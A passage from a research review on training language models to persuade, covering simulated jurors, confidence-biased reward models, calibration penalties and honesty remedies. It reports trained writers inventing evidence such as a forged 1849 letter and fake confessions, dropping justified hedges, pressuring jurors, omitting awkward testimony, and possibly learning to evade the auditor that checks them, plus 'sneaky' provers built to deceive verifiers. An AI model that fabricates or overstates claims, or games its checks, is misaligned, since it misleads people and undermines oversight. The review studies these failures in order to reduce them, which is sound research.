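If the belief score rises from −0.3 to 0.5 during a turn, the writer gets 0.4 points. Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the total change in belief, so they are the belief-shift reward from the Old Bailey game divided among the turns. The writer also gets 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge that rates the writer's strategy adds or subtracts up to 2 points.

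Adding the belief reward increased full acceptance from 35.8% to 52.5% of the 120 test scenarios. But when Liu and colleagues doubled the reward's weight, full acceptance reached only 30.0% at best, although the receiver's final belief score was just as high. A high belief score therefore did not reliably lead to acceptance, even though both measures came from the same simulated person.

These beliefs are "implicit" only in that the receiver doesn't express them in the conversation; they are still a model's answers about a character it is playing. Using probabilities instead of a plain yes or no adds less detail than it might seem, because 83% of the readings were very close to one extreme or the other.

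Liu and colleagues' simulation may also train the writer to follow rules specific to the simulation. The receiver's instructions tell it to end a conversation if the writer keeps repeating itself, and the writer's instructions advise it to ask about concerns before arguing and to switch quickly when an argument fails. After training, about 80% of the writer's opening messages contained such questions. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to reinforcement learning and write that the model had no explicit instruction about phases of conversation, which is hard to reconcile with advice headed "Diagnose first". They concede in an appendix that success partly measures how well a writer follows the disclosed advice.

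The writer also did well against receivers not used in training, winning full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of scenarios and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. The 30-point gap between two models playing the same characters suggests that the result depends heavily on which model plays the receiver. Liu and colleagues did not test the writer on people. The reward also does not depend on whether the writer's claims are true.

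### Receivers that follow an equation

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that a persona can set a juror's tone and preferences but leaves out the most important part, which is how the juror's belief should change when new evidence arrives. They write equations for this from psychology and economics into the receiver's instructions.

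Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that the defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is eight times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 8, which gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of guilt, but other rules for updating beliefs give different answers.

| How the juror updates | New belief in guilt | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | +47 points |
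| Conservative: moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires | 43% | +23 points |
| Underuses new evidence: takes the square root of the 8 | 41% | +21 points |
| Neglects the starting odds: takes the square root of 1 to 4 | 80% | +60 points |

The last two rows are cases of a model by the economist David Grether, which raises the starting odds to one power and the strength of the evidence to another. In a fourth rule, motivated updating, the juror weighs accuracy against the comfort of staying close to what they already believe.

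The same prosecutor with the same evidence would earn almost three times as much reward from the last juror as from the third. A writer trained on only one kind of juror could therefore learn a strategy that fails with the others.

Cheng and colleagues tested receivers on evidence from Old Bailey trials. Large models could follow the rules from instructions alone. Small models could not, but training them to do so with reinforcement learning reduced their errors in belief by 26.5% on parameter settings outside the training set. Small writers trained against a mixture of jurors changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than writers trained only against Bayesian jurors, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini.

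Without any instructions about updating, large models came fairly close to following Bayes' rule, which people often depart from. The receivers in these tests read a fixed list of evidence and nobody argued with them, so this result is compatible with the earlier finding that models abandon correct answers under pressure.

That difference also limits how useful the equations are for persuasion training. They describe how a juror should use evidence of a given strength, but the receiver still has to judge that strength itself. If it mistakes an invented statistic for strong evidence, it will be misled even if its reasoning is perfectly Bayesian. The Old Bailey records include the courts' verdicts, so researchers can compare simulated jurors with real ones. A close match would suggest that a receiver weighs testimony much as those courts did, but not that it responds to a prosecutor's choice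 of words as a person would.

### Tests on people

El and Zou tested one of their trained writers on people. They recruited 40 people online and kept the 38 who passed attention checks. Each person read about 25 pairs of sales pitches and chose the pitch in each pair that would make them more likely to buy the product. One pitch was by the untrained Llama writer and the other by the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained writer's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time.

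This is direct evidence that a preference learned from film characters played by GPT-4o-mini can carry over to people, though El and Zou overstate it slightly by calling it strong evidence of transfer. Their significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but the choices cover only 49 products, and 19 people judged each pair of pitches. If one pitch was plainly better, most of the 19 would have picked it. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2 (a figure assumed here for illustration), the result would no longer be statistically significant. Even if the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way, so the close match with the simulation is partly luck.

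We also learn almost nothing about the harms from this test. GPT-4o had flagged 2.6% of this writer's pitches for misrepresentation, so we would expect only about one among the 49 tested. People evidently liked the writer's ordinary pitches better, but we can't tell whether they would have rewarded the false ones. El and Zou did not test people on the election speeches or on Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation grew most. They point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, so training on real users' reactions might produce less harm.

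The benefits of Liang and colleagues' training on simulated customers also carried over to real customers, but both cases involve choosing products, where most readers have no strong position to defend. The benefits may carry over less on contested issues, because models and readers agree only slightly about which arguments change minds.

If GPT-4o-mini overrates signs of credibility, as other models have done, it might reward an invented figure that people would ignore. To test this, researchers could show GPT-4o-mini and human readers pairs of posts that are identical except for such a figure, and also give some of the readers the original article.

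## Whether the reward pays for overstated certainty

A model can mislead without inventing anything, by overstating how certain a claim is. Suppose its only evidence is one weak study suggesting that a congestion charge cut traffic by a fifth. If it writes that the charge "cut traffic by a fifth" rather than "probably cut traffic by a fifth", it expresses more confidence without having any more evidence.

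Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the claims turn out to be right. A model that says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers is calibrated if it gets 90 right and overconfident by 30 points if it gets 60 right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose the model is 90% sure of 60 answers and gets 42 of them right (70%), and is 60% sure of the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

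The worry about persuasion training is that people prefer assertive text, reward models learn this preference, and writing models trained on those rewards then express more certainty than the evidence supports.

### Whether people prefer an assertive tone

The main evidence on raters comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), in which language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The models received hidden instructions to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way, among other styles. One group of crowdworkers rated quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each text was.

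Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. To see which errors the crowdworkers missed, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 texts themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers underestimated factual errors in general, especially in assertive texts. The cautious texts had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers thought they had more.

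The correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the ratings, since better texts may also sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also told models to act as if they didn't know the topic, which could make the content worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could reasonably mark that answer down regardless of its tone.

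*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges more directly. When the researchers put hedges only on an AI system's wrong statements, people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones barely changed. When the system chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges were on wrong statements. Acceptance of the correct statements it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, although the overall differences in this condition were not statistically significant.

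The first result is good for an assistant, because well-placed hedges stop people from accepting errors. But a persuasiveness reward penalizes the same drop in acceptance, which gives the writer an incentive to remove every hedge that readers notice, including justified ones.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that human judges who had a reference answer to compare against based their verdicts on whether an answer was correct, not on how certain it sounded, but people reading an argument rarely have a reference answer.

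### Whether reward models prefer it too

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of an existing response, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the original response.

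*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in newer reward models when certainty was expressed in ordinary words instead of numbers. The study tested five models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. It compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on general-knowledge, reasoning and maths questions. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, but all five scored the direct version higher. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by 22.6% on average.

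Language models that act as judges can have the same problem even when they are given the reference answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers without hedges but only 48% after the researchers added them. For the larger Llama 3 70B, acceptance fell only from 95% to 92%, so using a more capable judge may remove much of the bias.

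Phrases such as "very confidently" also lowered acceptance a little, to 90% with the smaller judge. These judges most often accepted statements with neither hedges nor emphasis. A writing model trained to persuade them would be more likely to drop "probably" than to add "certainly", and a check that counts only emphatic words would miss the dropped hedges.

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows how quickly hedges could disappear. Suppose a writer hedges 40% of its uncertain claims and each hedge costs one point. After training, it would hedge 20% of them at β = 1 and 8% at β = 0.5. (The starting share and the cost are invented.)

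A length penalty could add to the pressure to overstate certainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work showing that models can write longer responses when they are uncertain, because they hedge, qualify and elaborate. Penalising length, as ToMAP's reward did, might therefore remove some hedges along with the padding.

### Whether training makes models overclaim

Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of models before and after training on human preferences, using multiple-choice commonsense questions. The models' stated confidence varied before training, but afterwards they gave almost every answer a high confidence score.

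That doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO training made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered without reasoning first, its calibration error fell on four of six datasets. Mistral 7B's rose on five of six, by less than 0.02 each time.

Llama's calibration error on the common-sense questions may have fallen because its accuracy rose more than its stated confidence. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, while calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.17. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was accuracy plus calibration error, which rose only from about 93% to 94%. Persuasion training gives less reason to expect accuracy to improve, because the reward doesn't depend on being right.

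In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On HotpotQA itself, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

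By the same calculation, average stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100% in both cases. It also no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence half the time, the same as chance.

None of the judges in this experiment favored confident wording, but the reward didn't penalize the model for being confidently wrong. So removing a judge's bias toward confident wording may not be enough to prevent overclaiming, though such a bias can make it worse.

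Recent models still often sound sure when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of models' wrong answers. Hedged answers were still more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones (64% against 40%). These figures can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from training on preferences.

### What is known about persuasive writing

The evidence on reward models comes from questions and general instructions, and the evidence that training raises stated confidence comes only from question answering. In most of the training experiments, the model gave its confidence as a number when asked. The rater study used product descriptions, which are meant to sell something, rather than arguments. No one appears to have published a count of how often the same model hedged its arguments before and after persuasion training.

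Wei and colleagues come closest with a tactic they call belief coercion, telling the receiver what probability or verdict to reach. It was among the tactics that grew most in their Old Bailey games and among those most strongly associated with larger belief shifts. One trained prosecutor wrote, "I urge you to update your belief."

That wording is pressure more than stated certainty, and a human juror might find it odd. It may have come from the prosecutor's instructions, which describe a judge who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The receiver was also a language model, and such models learn to follow instructions, so a direct order may work better on it than on a person.

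Wei and colleagues also tested whether the writers recognised their own fabrications. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three points in training, then asked the writers from each point whether the claims were true of the case. Writers from later in training accepted more of the same false claims. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of their own prosecution than when asked separately. Training may therefore affect both how much confidence a writer states and how well it can recognise that a claim deserves less. However, the fabrications from late in training were easier to spot.

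Cheng and You report that their trained writers provided "more calibration". The policy claims in their study have no recorded right answer, so for those claims the finding can't show that persuasion training improves calibration in the sense used here.

Persuasion training may also have less hedging to remove than one would expect. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared people and language models trying to persuade quiz-takers. The people used hedging words about 40% more often than the models, which used far more words of extreme emphasis. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of persuasion training.

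Overclaiming can grow even if the tone stays the same. Selection made the open models in the *Science* experiments slightly less accurate, so if their claims sounded as certain as before, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened.

### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. In one, called PPO-M, they trained the reward model further on responses with high and low confidence scores attached. It learned to give higher rewards to high confidence on responses people had preferred and to low confidence on responses they had rejected.

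The other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores the rest, and then adjusts the score:

reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

A response that scores one point above the average gains 0.8 if it states 90% confidence. A response that scores one point below the average loses 0.8 if it states 90% and gains 0.8 if it states 10%.

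On the common-sense questions, PPO-M reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.12 and PPO-C reduced it to 0.05, with no loss of accuracy. On school maths problems that the model answered without working, it was right only about one time in ten, and PPO-C reduced its calibration error only from 0.88 to 0.80.

Both methods assume that a preferred or high-scoring response is probably a good one, without checking whether it is correct. That assumption is reasonable for factual questions but fails for a persuasiveness score. An argument with a striking invented figure may score above average, and PPO-C would then give the writer a higher reward for sounding sure of it. The writer's confidence would become calibrated to how convincing the argument is rather than to whether it is true.

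Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal calculations instead. They took pairs of answers that differed only in hedging, averaged the difference in the model's internal activity, and treated the result as the direction representing a hedge. They then subtracted this direction before the model calculated its score. The bias shrank in all five models. Models now scored the direct wording higher when they could already distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and the hedged wording higher when they couldn't.

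Removing a judge's preference for confidence works when that preference is a mistake about quality. But if hedged claims really do persuade people less, a judge that predicts belief shift should score them lower. Removing the preference would then make it a worse judge of persuasion, so a designer would have to accept some loss of persuasiveness to get honesty about uncertainty.

### Making overclaiming costly

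Damani and colleagues asked the model to state a confidence q with each answer and used this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and is common in forecasting. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The table shows the reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

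| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If the reward depended only on correctness, it would average 0.60 in every row, so claiming certainty would not lower it. With the Brier score, raising stated confidence from an honest 60% to 100% gains 0.16 when the answer is right and loses 0.64 when it is wrong.

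If p is the true chance that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence, the average reward simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, and the first is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore has no incentive to choose a worse answer just because it can be more certain about it.

Not every proper scoring rule has this advantage. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an honestly stated confidence of 60% would earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that their result needs a rule with bounded penalties, such as the Brier score.

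On HotpotQA, calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone, with similar accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On the six other datasets, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. That is a large improvement, but confidence that is typically off by 21 points is still far from reliable. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains models on a similar principle, and *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward to confidence stated during reasoning.

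Adding a Brier penalty to a persuasiveness reward would help only if its weight were large enough. Suppose the judge's score rises by b points as stated confidence goes from 0 to 100%, and the Brier penalty is subtracted from that score. A writer with probability p of being right then maximizes its reward by stating a confidence of p + b/2, up to 100%. With b = 0.4, a writer with a 60% chance of being right would state 80%, and with b = 0.8 it would state 100%. Doubling the weight on the Brier penalty halves the exaggeration.

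The penalty also needs a record of what is true, so, as with debate, it only works for factual claims such as the one about traffic, not for the conclusion that cities should charge drivers.

Damani and colleagues' model outputs its confidence as a number in a separate field after its answer, but in an argument the confidence appears in words such as "probably" and "shows". Unless the training also scores that wording, a model could enter 60% in the field and still write, without qualification, that the charge cut traffic by a fifth.

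## Whether the reward can be repaired

A Brier penalty discourages one kind of misleading text. Wei and colleagues looked for similar ways to discourage invented evidence and pressure. The case for trying is that the problem may be a reward that ignores how the writer wins, rather than persuasion itself. Barristers also want to win, and they still persuade juries even though they face punishment for misleading the court. A reward that also depended on how the writer wins might keep most of the gains.

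The best evidence for this view is that honest methods such as logical appeal were also associated with larger belief shifts in the Old Bailey games. Wei and colleagues divided the writers' methods into 42 strategies, permitting 31 and forbidding 11. Of the forbidden ones, four are distortive, such as inventing evidence, and seven are coercive, such as making threats or misstating the burden of proof. Several permitted strategies were still associated with belief shift after controlling for differences between cases, writers and prompts. A writer that gave up the forbidden strategies would therefore still have ways to raise its reward.

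However, some forbidden strategies were even more strongly linked to belief shift, and the permitted ones aren't always honest. Anchoring, a permitted strategy that was also linked to larger shifts, gives people an early reference point that influences their later judgements, and it can work even when the reference point is irrelevant. The permitted list also includes time pressure, playing to what people already believe, and appeals to guilt and fear, so a writer could avoid all 11 forbidden strategies and still be manipulative.

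### Instructions and clean examples

The prosecutor's basic prompt in the Old Bailey game already includes the instruction to "be honest about what you present". Wei and colleagues first tried a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies and banned 11 of them. Before any reinforcement learning, the longer prompt reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 6.2% for a writer with 4 billion parameters and by 13.8% for one with 8 billion.

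The writers were then fine-tuned on 614 games in which a model acting as auditor had found no forbidden strategy. The reductions were 19.2% and 27.2% when the games came from the writer itself. With games from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, they were 45.1% for the smaller writer and 16.4% for the larger.

Most of this improvement faded over 100 steps of training on belief shift, although the writers that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum suggests this is because clean examples change how often the writer starts out using a strategy, but not the reward for using it. Wei and colleagues set β to 0.01. At that value, if clean examples halve the odds that a writer forges an exhibit, a forgery needs to move the juror's belief by only 0.007 more than an honest argument for training to eventually restore the original odds.

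In one assault trial, a writer with the full list of banned strategies promised in its plan to make no false claims. It then introduced in its argument a threatening letter, dated 1 November 1849, that appears nowhere in the evidence.

### Teaching the writer to spot fabrications

That model may not have recognised the letter as its own fabrication, since training on belief shift also makes writing models worse at recognising what they have made up. Wei and colleagues therefore added a second training task, in which the model labelled statements about a case as true or false.

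Half the statements were either real evidence or fabricated claims. The fabrications averaged fewer than 10 words and the real evidence about 33, so a writer could have learned to tell them apart by length alone. To prevent this, the other half were either real evidence with one detail changed to make it false, or paraphrased real evidence, which was still true.

After the extra training, the writers were almost perfect at spotting fabrications in cases they had not seen, but they used about as many forbidden strategies per game as writers without it. The training rewarded them for recognising false claims but did not remove the persuasion task's reward for making them.

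### A price for each violation

The remedy that worked best changed the reward itself:

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

Suppose one message raises the juror's belief by 0.40 but uses two forbidden strategies, and an honest message raises it by 0.25. Leaving aside the format score, the penalty reduces the first message's reward to 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, while the honest message earns 0.25. Training therefore favours the honest message instead of the first, which would have earned more without the penalty.

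After 200 steps with the penalty, the number of forbidden strategies fell by 56.7% for the smaller writer and 55.3% for the larger. For writers that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's clean games, it fell by 72.1% and 60.5%. Wei and colleagues don't specify the baseline for these percentages. The pattern was similar with a 14-billion-parameter writer and with a different model as the juror.

The penalty also limited the gain in persuasiveness. With it, belief shift rose by 27.3% for the smaller writer and 26.0% for the larger, or by 31.0% and 48.5% after the clean games. Under the basic prompt and without a penalty, it had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller writer and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, increases of about 76% and 132%. The starting points may differ, but these figures suggest that the penalised writers kept only between a fifth and two fifths of the gain. Some of the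 lost gain had come from forged evidence, which an honest persuader could not use.

One theft case shows the repair working. A sailor's clothes had been found under a bed in the defendants' lodgings. The writer trained without a penalty invented a handwritten confession and surveillance camera footage, although the Old Bailey records end in 1913. The writer trained with one relied on the discovery of the clothes, a locked door and the defendants' denials. After two rounds the juror put the chance of guilt at 82% and voted to convict.

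But in those two rounds, the penalised writer left out testimony from a defendant's wife that she had carried the bag into the front room herself. Leaving out awkward evidence isn't on the forbidden list, and the task encourages it by having the prosecutor choose what to reveal.

The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, perhaps partly because it applies once per strategy, however often the writer uses it. Suppose every invented exhibit adds 0.15 to the juror's belief. After the 0.30 penalty, one exhibit changes the reward by 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15, but three change it by 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Once a writer has invented one exhibit, each additional one increases its reward. Writers trained without a penalty invented more than six claims per game against a stubborn juror. The auditor already counts these claims, so penalizing each one would be easy to try.

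Even a correctly applied penalty may be too small. If a forged confession raises the juror's belief by 0.80, it still earns a reward of 0.50 after the 0.30 penalty, twice as much as the honest message. A larger penalty would prevent this, but honest writers would then lose more reward whenever the auditor wrongly flagged them.

### When the auditor misses a violation

If the auditor misses one of the two violations in the earlier example, the dishonest message earns 0.10, still less than the honest one. If it misses both, the dishonest message earns 0.40, more than the honest one. If the auditor catches each violation with the same probability, the dishonest message earns less on average as long as that probability is above 25%, which seems easy to achieve.

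As with invented statistics, however, training can make the violations that escape notice more common. Suppose 80% of a writer's messages are honest and 20% contain two violations. The auditor catches both violations in nine out of ten of these dishonest messages and neither in the rest. With the same belief gains as before, the formula for the optimum gives these shares:

| Message | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
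|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 90% | 67% |
| Dishonest, caught | 18% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Dishonest, missed | 2% | 10% | 33% |

Dishonesty has halved at β = 0.1 and risen by two thirds at β = 0.05, but the auditor finds almost none in either trained version. At Wei and colleagues' value of 0.01, nearly every message at the optimum would be a violation that the auditor misses, although 200 steps of training may stop far short of the optimum.

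Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which played the juror in the main experiments, also audited the writers during training and counted their violations at the end. The final count would therefore have fallen whether the writers had become honest or had learned to avoid detection.

Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, and the students agreed with 95% of them. This is reassuring about ordinary violations, but the students saw the auditor's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. The sample included penalised writers at step 100, while the largest reductions come from step 200. A better test would use a different auditor for the final count, or have people judge the step 200 games without seeing the verdicts.

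None of the remedies changed the juror. The juror is told that the prosecutor may leave evidence out but that whatever the prosecutor reveals "is always true". A juror that follows these instructions has no reason to doubt a forged confession, so the game rewards forgery unusually well. Giving the juror the list of evidence, or just removing that assurance, might reduce the incentive to forge even without a penalty.

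### Rewards that start from the right answer

A large enough gain in belief can outweigh a penalty. Another design puts correctness first, so that no amount of persuasion can make up for a wrong answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. The prover is instructed to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It should convince the verifier in both roles, using correct solutions when helpful and wrong ones when sneaky.

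In the theory behind the game, any solution that fits the prover's role must earn more than any that doesn't, and among those that fit, the more convincing one must earn more. One reward that satisfies both rules gives 1 plus the verifier's score to a solution that fits the role, and 0 to one that doesn't. A helpful prover then earns 1.1 for a correct solution that the verifier scores at 0.1, and nothing for a wrong solution that the verifier scores at 0.95.

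Training alternates between the two models. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, including incorrect ones from sneaky provers in earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the improved verifier. This deals with part of the problem in the Old Bailey game, where the auditor stayed the same while the writer learned.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". But people found the correctness-only model's solutions hard to check, and in Wen and colleagues' control runs, rewarding only correct answers also did little to improve the arguments. Both results suggest that a reward for being convincing can be useful when correctness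 takes priority.

The method also makes the model good at deception. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so anyone who can change the instructions can get wrong solutions whose errors are hard to find.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) links arguments to true labels in another way. A writer model produces arguments for and against a claim, and a scoring model rates each from 0 to 1. A fixed formula combines the ratings into a strength for the claim. The claim counts as true if its strength is at least two thirds, false if it is at most one third, and uncertain if it is in between.

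Suppose the claim is that a congestion charge cuts traffic. Two supporting arguments score 0.6 and 0.5, and one opposing argument scores 0.4. The formula gives the supporting side 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the opposing side 0.4. The claim's score starts at 0.5 and rises by half the difference, to 0.7. The writer earns the maximum of 100 points if the correct label is "true" and 80 if it is "uncertain", but loses 10 if it is "false". The reward depends on whether the whole set of arguments leads to the right conclusion, not on how strong one side looks.

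Training the writer this way had little effect. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 59.1% on one set of 750 claims, a gain of four or five correct verdicts, and from 40.6% to 42.6% on a set of real-world claims. Training the scoring model, which weighs the arguments, helped much more, raising accuracy to 67.7% and 46.0% in its best version. Training both did slightly worse than training the scoring model alone.

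Individual arguments can still be false. Freedman and colleagues did not tie them to retrieved evidence, so an argument that cites an invented study to support a true claim could earn full reward.

Both designs need a known right answer during training, which rules them out for questions such as whether cities should charge drivers. The "uncertain" label doesn't solve this. Freedman and colleagues took the uncertain claims in one of their tests from debate topics but removed statements of opinion, including any with the word "should".

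### Penalising false beliefs

In many persuasive conversations, people disagree about what to do but could check the facts. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used this difference to train a model that persuades a buyer to view a house. The buyer decides whether to visit, but the house's five features have known values: it has a garage and a basement but no backyard, it isn't big, and the neighbourhood isn't quiet.

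Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the buyer's beliefs with the facts before and after the conversation. Suppose the buyer starts out 50% sure that the house has each of five features. Each belief is off by 0.5, for a total of 2.5. If the seller truthfully mentions only the garage and basement, and the buyer believes it, the total falls to 1.5. If the seller also falsely claims there is a backyard, the total is 2.0, and if it instead admits there isn't one, the total is 1.0. The measure is the change in this total divided by the number of messages from the seller.

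This reward favours telling the buyer about the house's faults over staying silent, which a list of forbidden strategies does not. It can also penalise true statements that leave a false impression. But it gives every feature equal weight, so two true statements about the garage and basement can outweigh a lie about the backyard, even if the buyer only wants a backyard.

Abdulhai and colleagues used PPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reduce belief misalignment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, which is the 77.6% reduction reported in their abstract. The base model they started from scored 0.42, so the reduction from that model was 74%.

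The task score fell from 0.52 to 0.40, a drop of nearly a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues write that there was no significant sacrifice in performance. A version trained with a different algorithm to pursue both goals scored about the same on the task, at 0.41, and had a belief misalignment of 0.29. Honesty may not have caused the loss, because a version trained only to do well on the task also scored 0.40. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues kept the task score at 0.52 and reduced belief misalignment to 0.25, which may be the better compromise.

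Prompting for honesty was unreliable here too. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's belief misalignment score rose from 0.67 by default to 0.75 when it was told to be truthful.

People's ratings of deception in 60 dialogues correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, higher than with the other measures tested. But belief misalignment then served as both the training reward and the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit the measure's errors would also have scored well.

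This approach needs the relevant facts but not a correct decision. Wei and colleagues' penalty likewise needs a list of evidence but not the right verdict. A team could use either to train a writer to argue for a congestion charge, provided it supplied the facts and accepted that the reward would leave the question of values open. If the list is closed, the auditor would also have to treat true facts that aren't on it as invented.

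### Checking the reasoning instead

A reward can also target bad reasoning without needing a right answer or a list of facts. In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write four fallacious alternatives to each of 1,968 short arguments. They used 13 types of fallacy, such as generalising from too few cases or mistaking coincidence for cause. They then trained models to prefer the original arguments and, at the same time, to identify the type of fallacy in each alternative.

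GPT-4 judged 34.5% of a Llama 2 model's arguments fallacious after ordinary fine-tuning and 17% after the new training. For a Mistral model, the share fell from 32.5% to 19.5%. Human judges preferred the newly trained Llama model's arguments in 46% of comparisons and the ordinary fine-tuned version's in 23%.

Most of the improvement came from a drop in faulty generalisations, from 27.5% of the Llama model's arguments to 7%. Appeals to emotion rose from 1% to 2.5%, and also rose for Mistral. On 100 topics from another source, the Llama model's overall fallacy rate fell only from 58% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Faulty generalisations didn't fall on these topics, and appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 12%.

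Defining the fallacies in the prompt, with examples, reduced the original Llama 2 model's fallacy rate from 55% to 21% on a set of 100 topics, nearly as much as the training did. Instructions may have worked better here than in the Old Bailey game because the model wasn't also being trained to change anyone's beliefs. Nobody has shown that either the prompt or the fallacy training would still work if it were.

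Checking arguments for fallacies suits contested questions because people can reason badly on either side. Someone who argues against congestion charges because one friend dislikes them is generalising from a single case, whatever the right policy is. But this check doesn't verify facts, so a writer could remove the fallacy by replacing the friend with an invented survey of 10,000 drivers. An auditor with a list of evidence would catch the invented survey but might accept a bad inference from a real one, so a model trained to persuade would need both checks.
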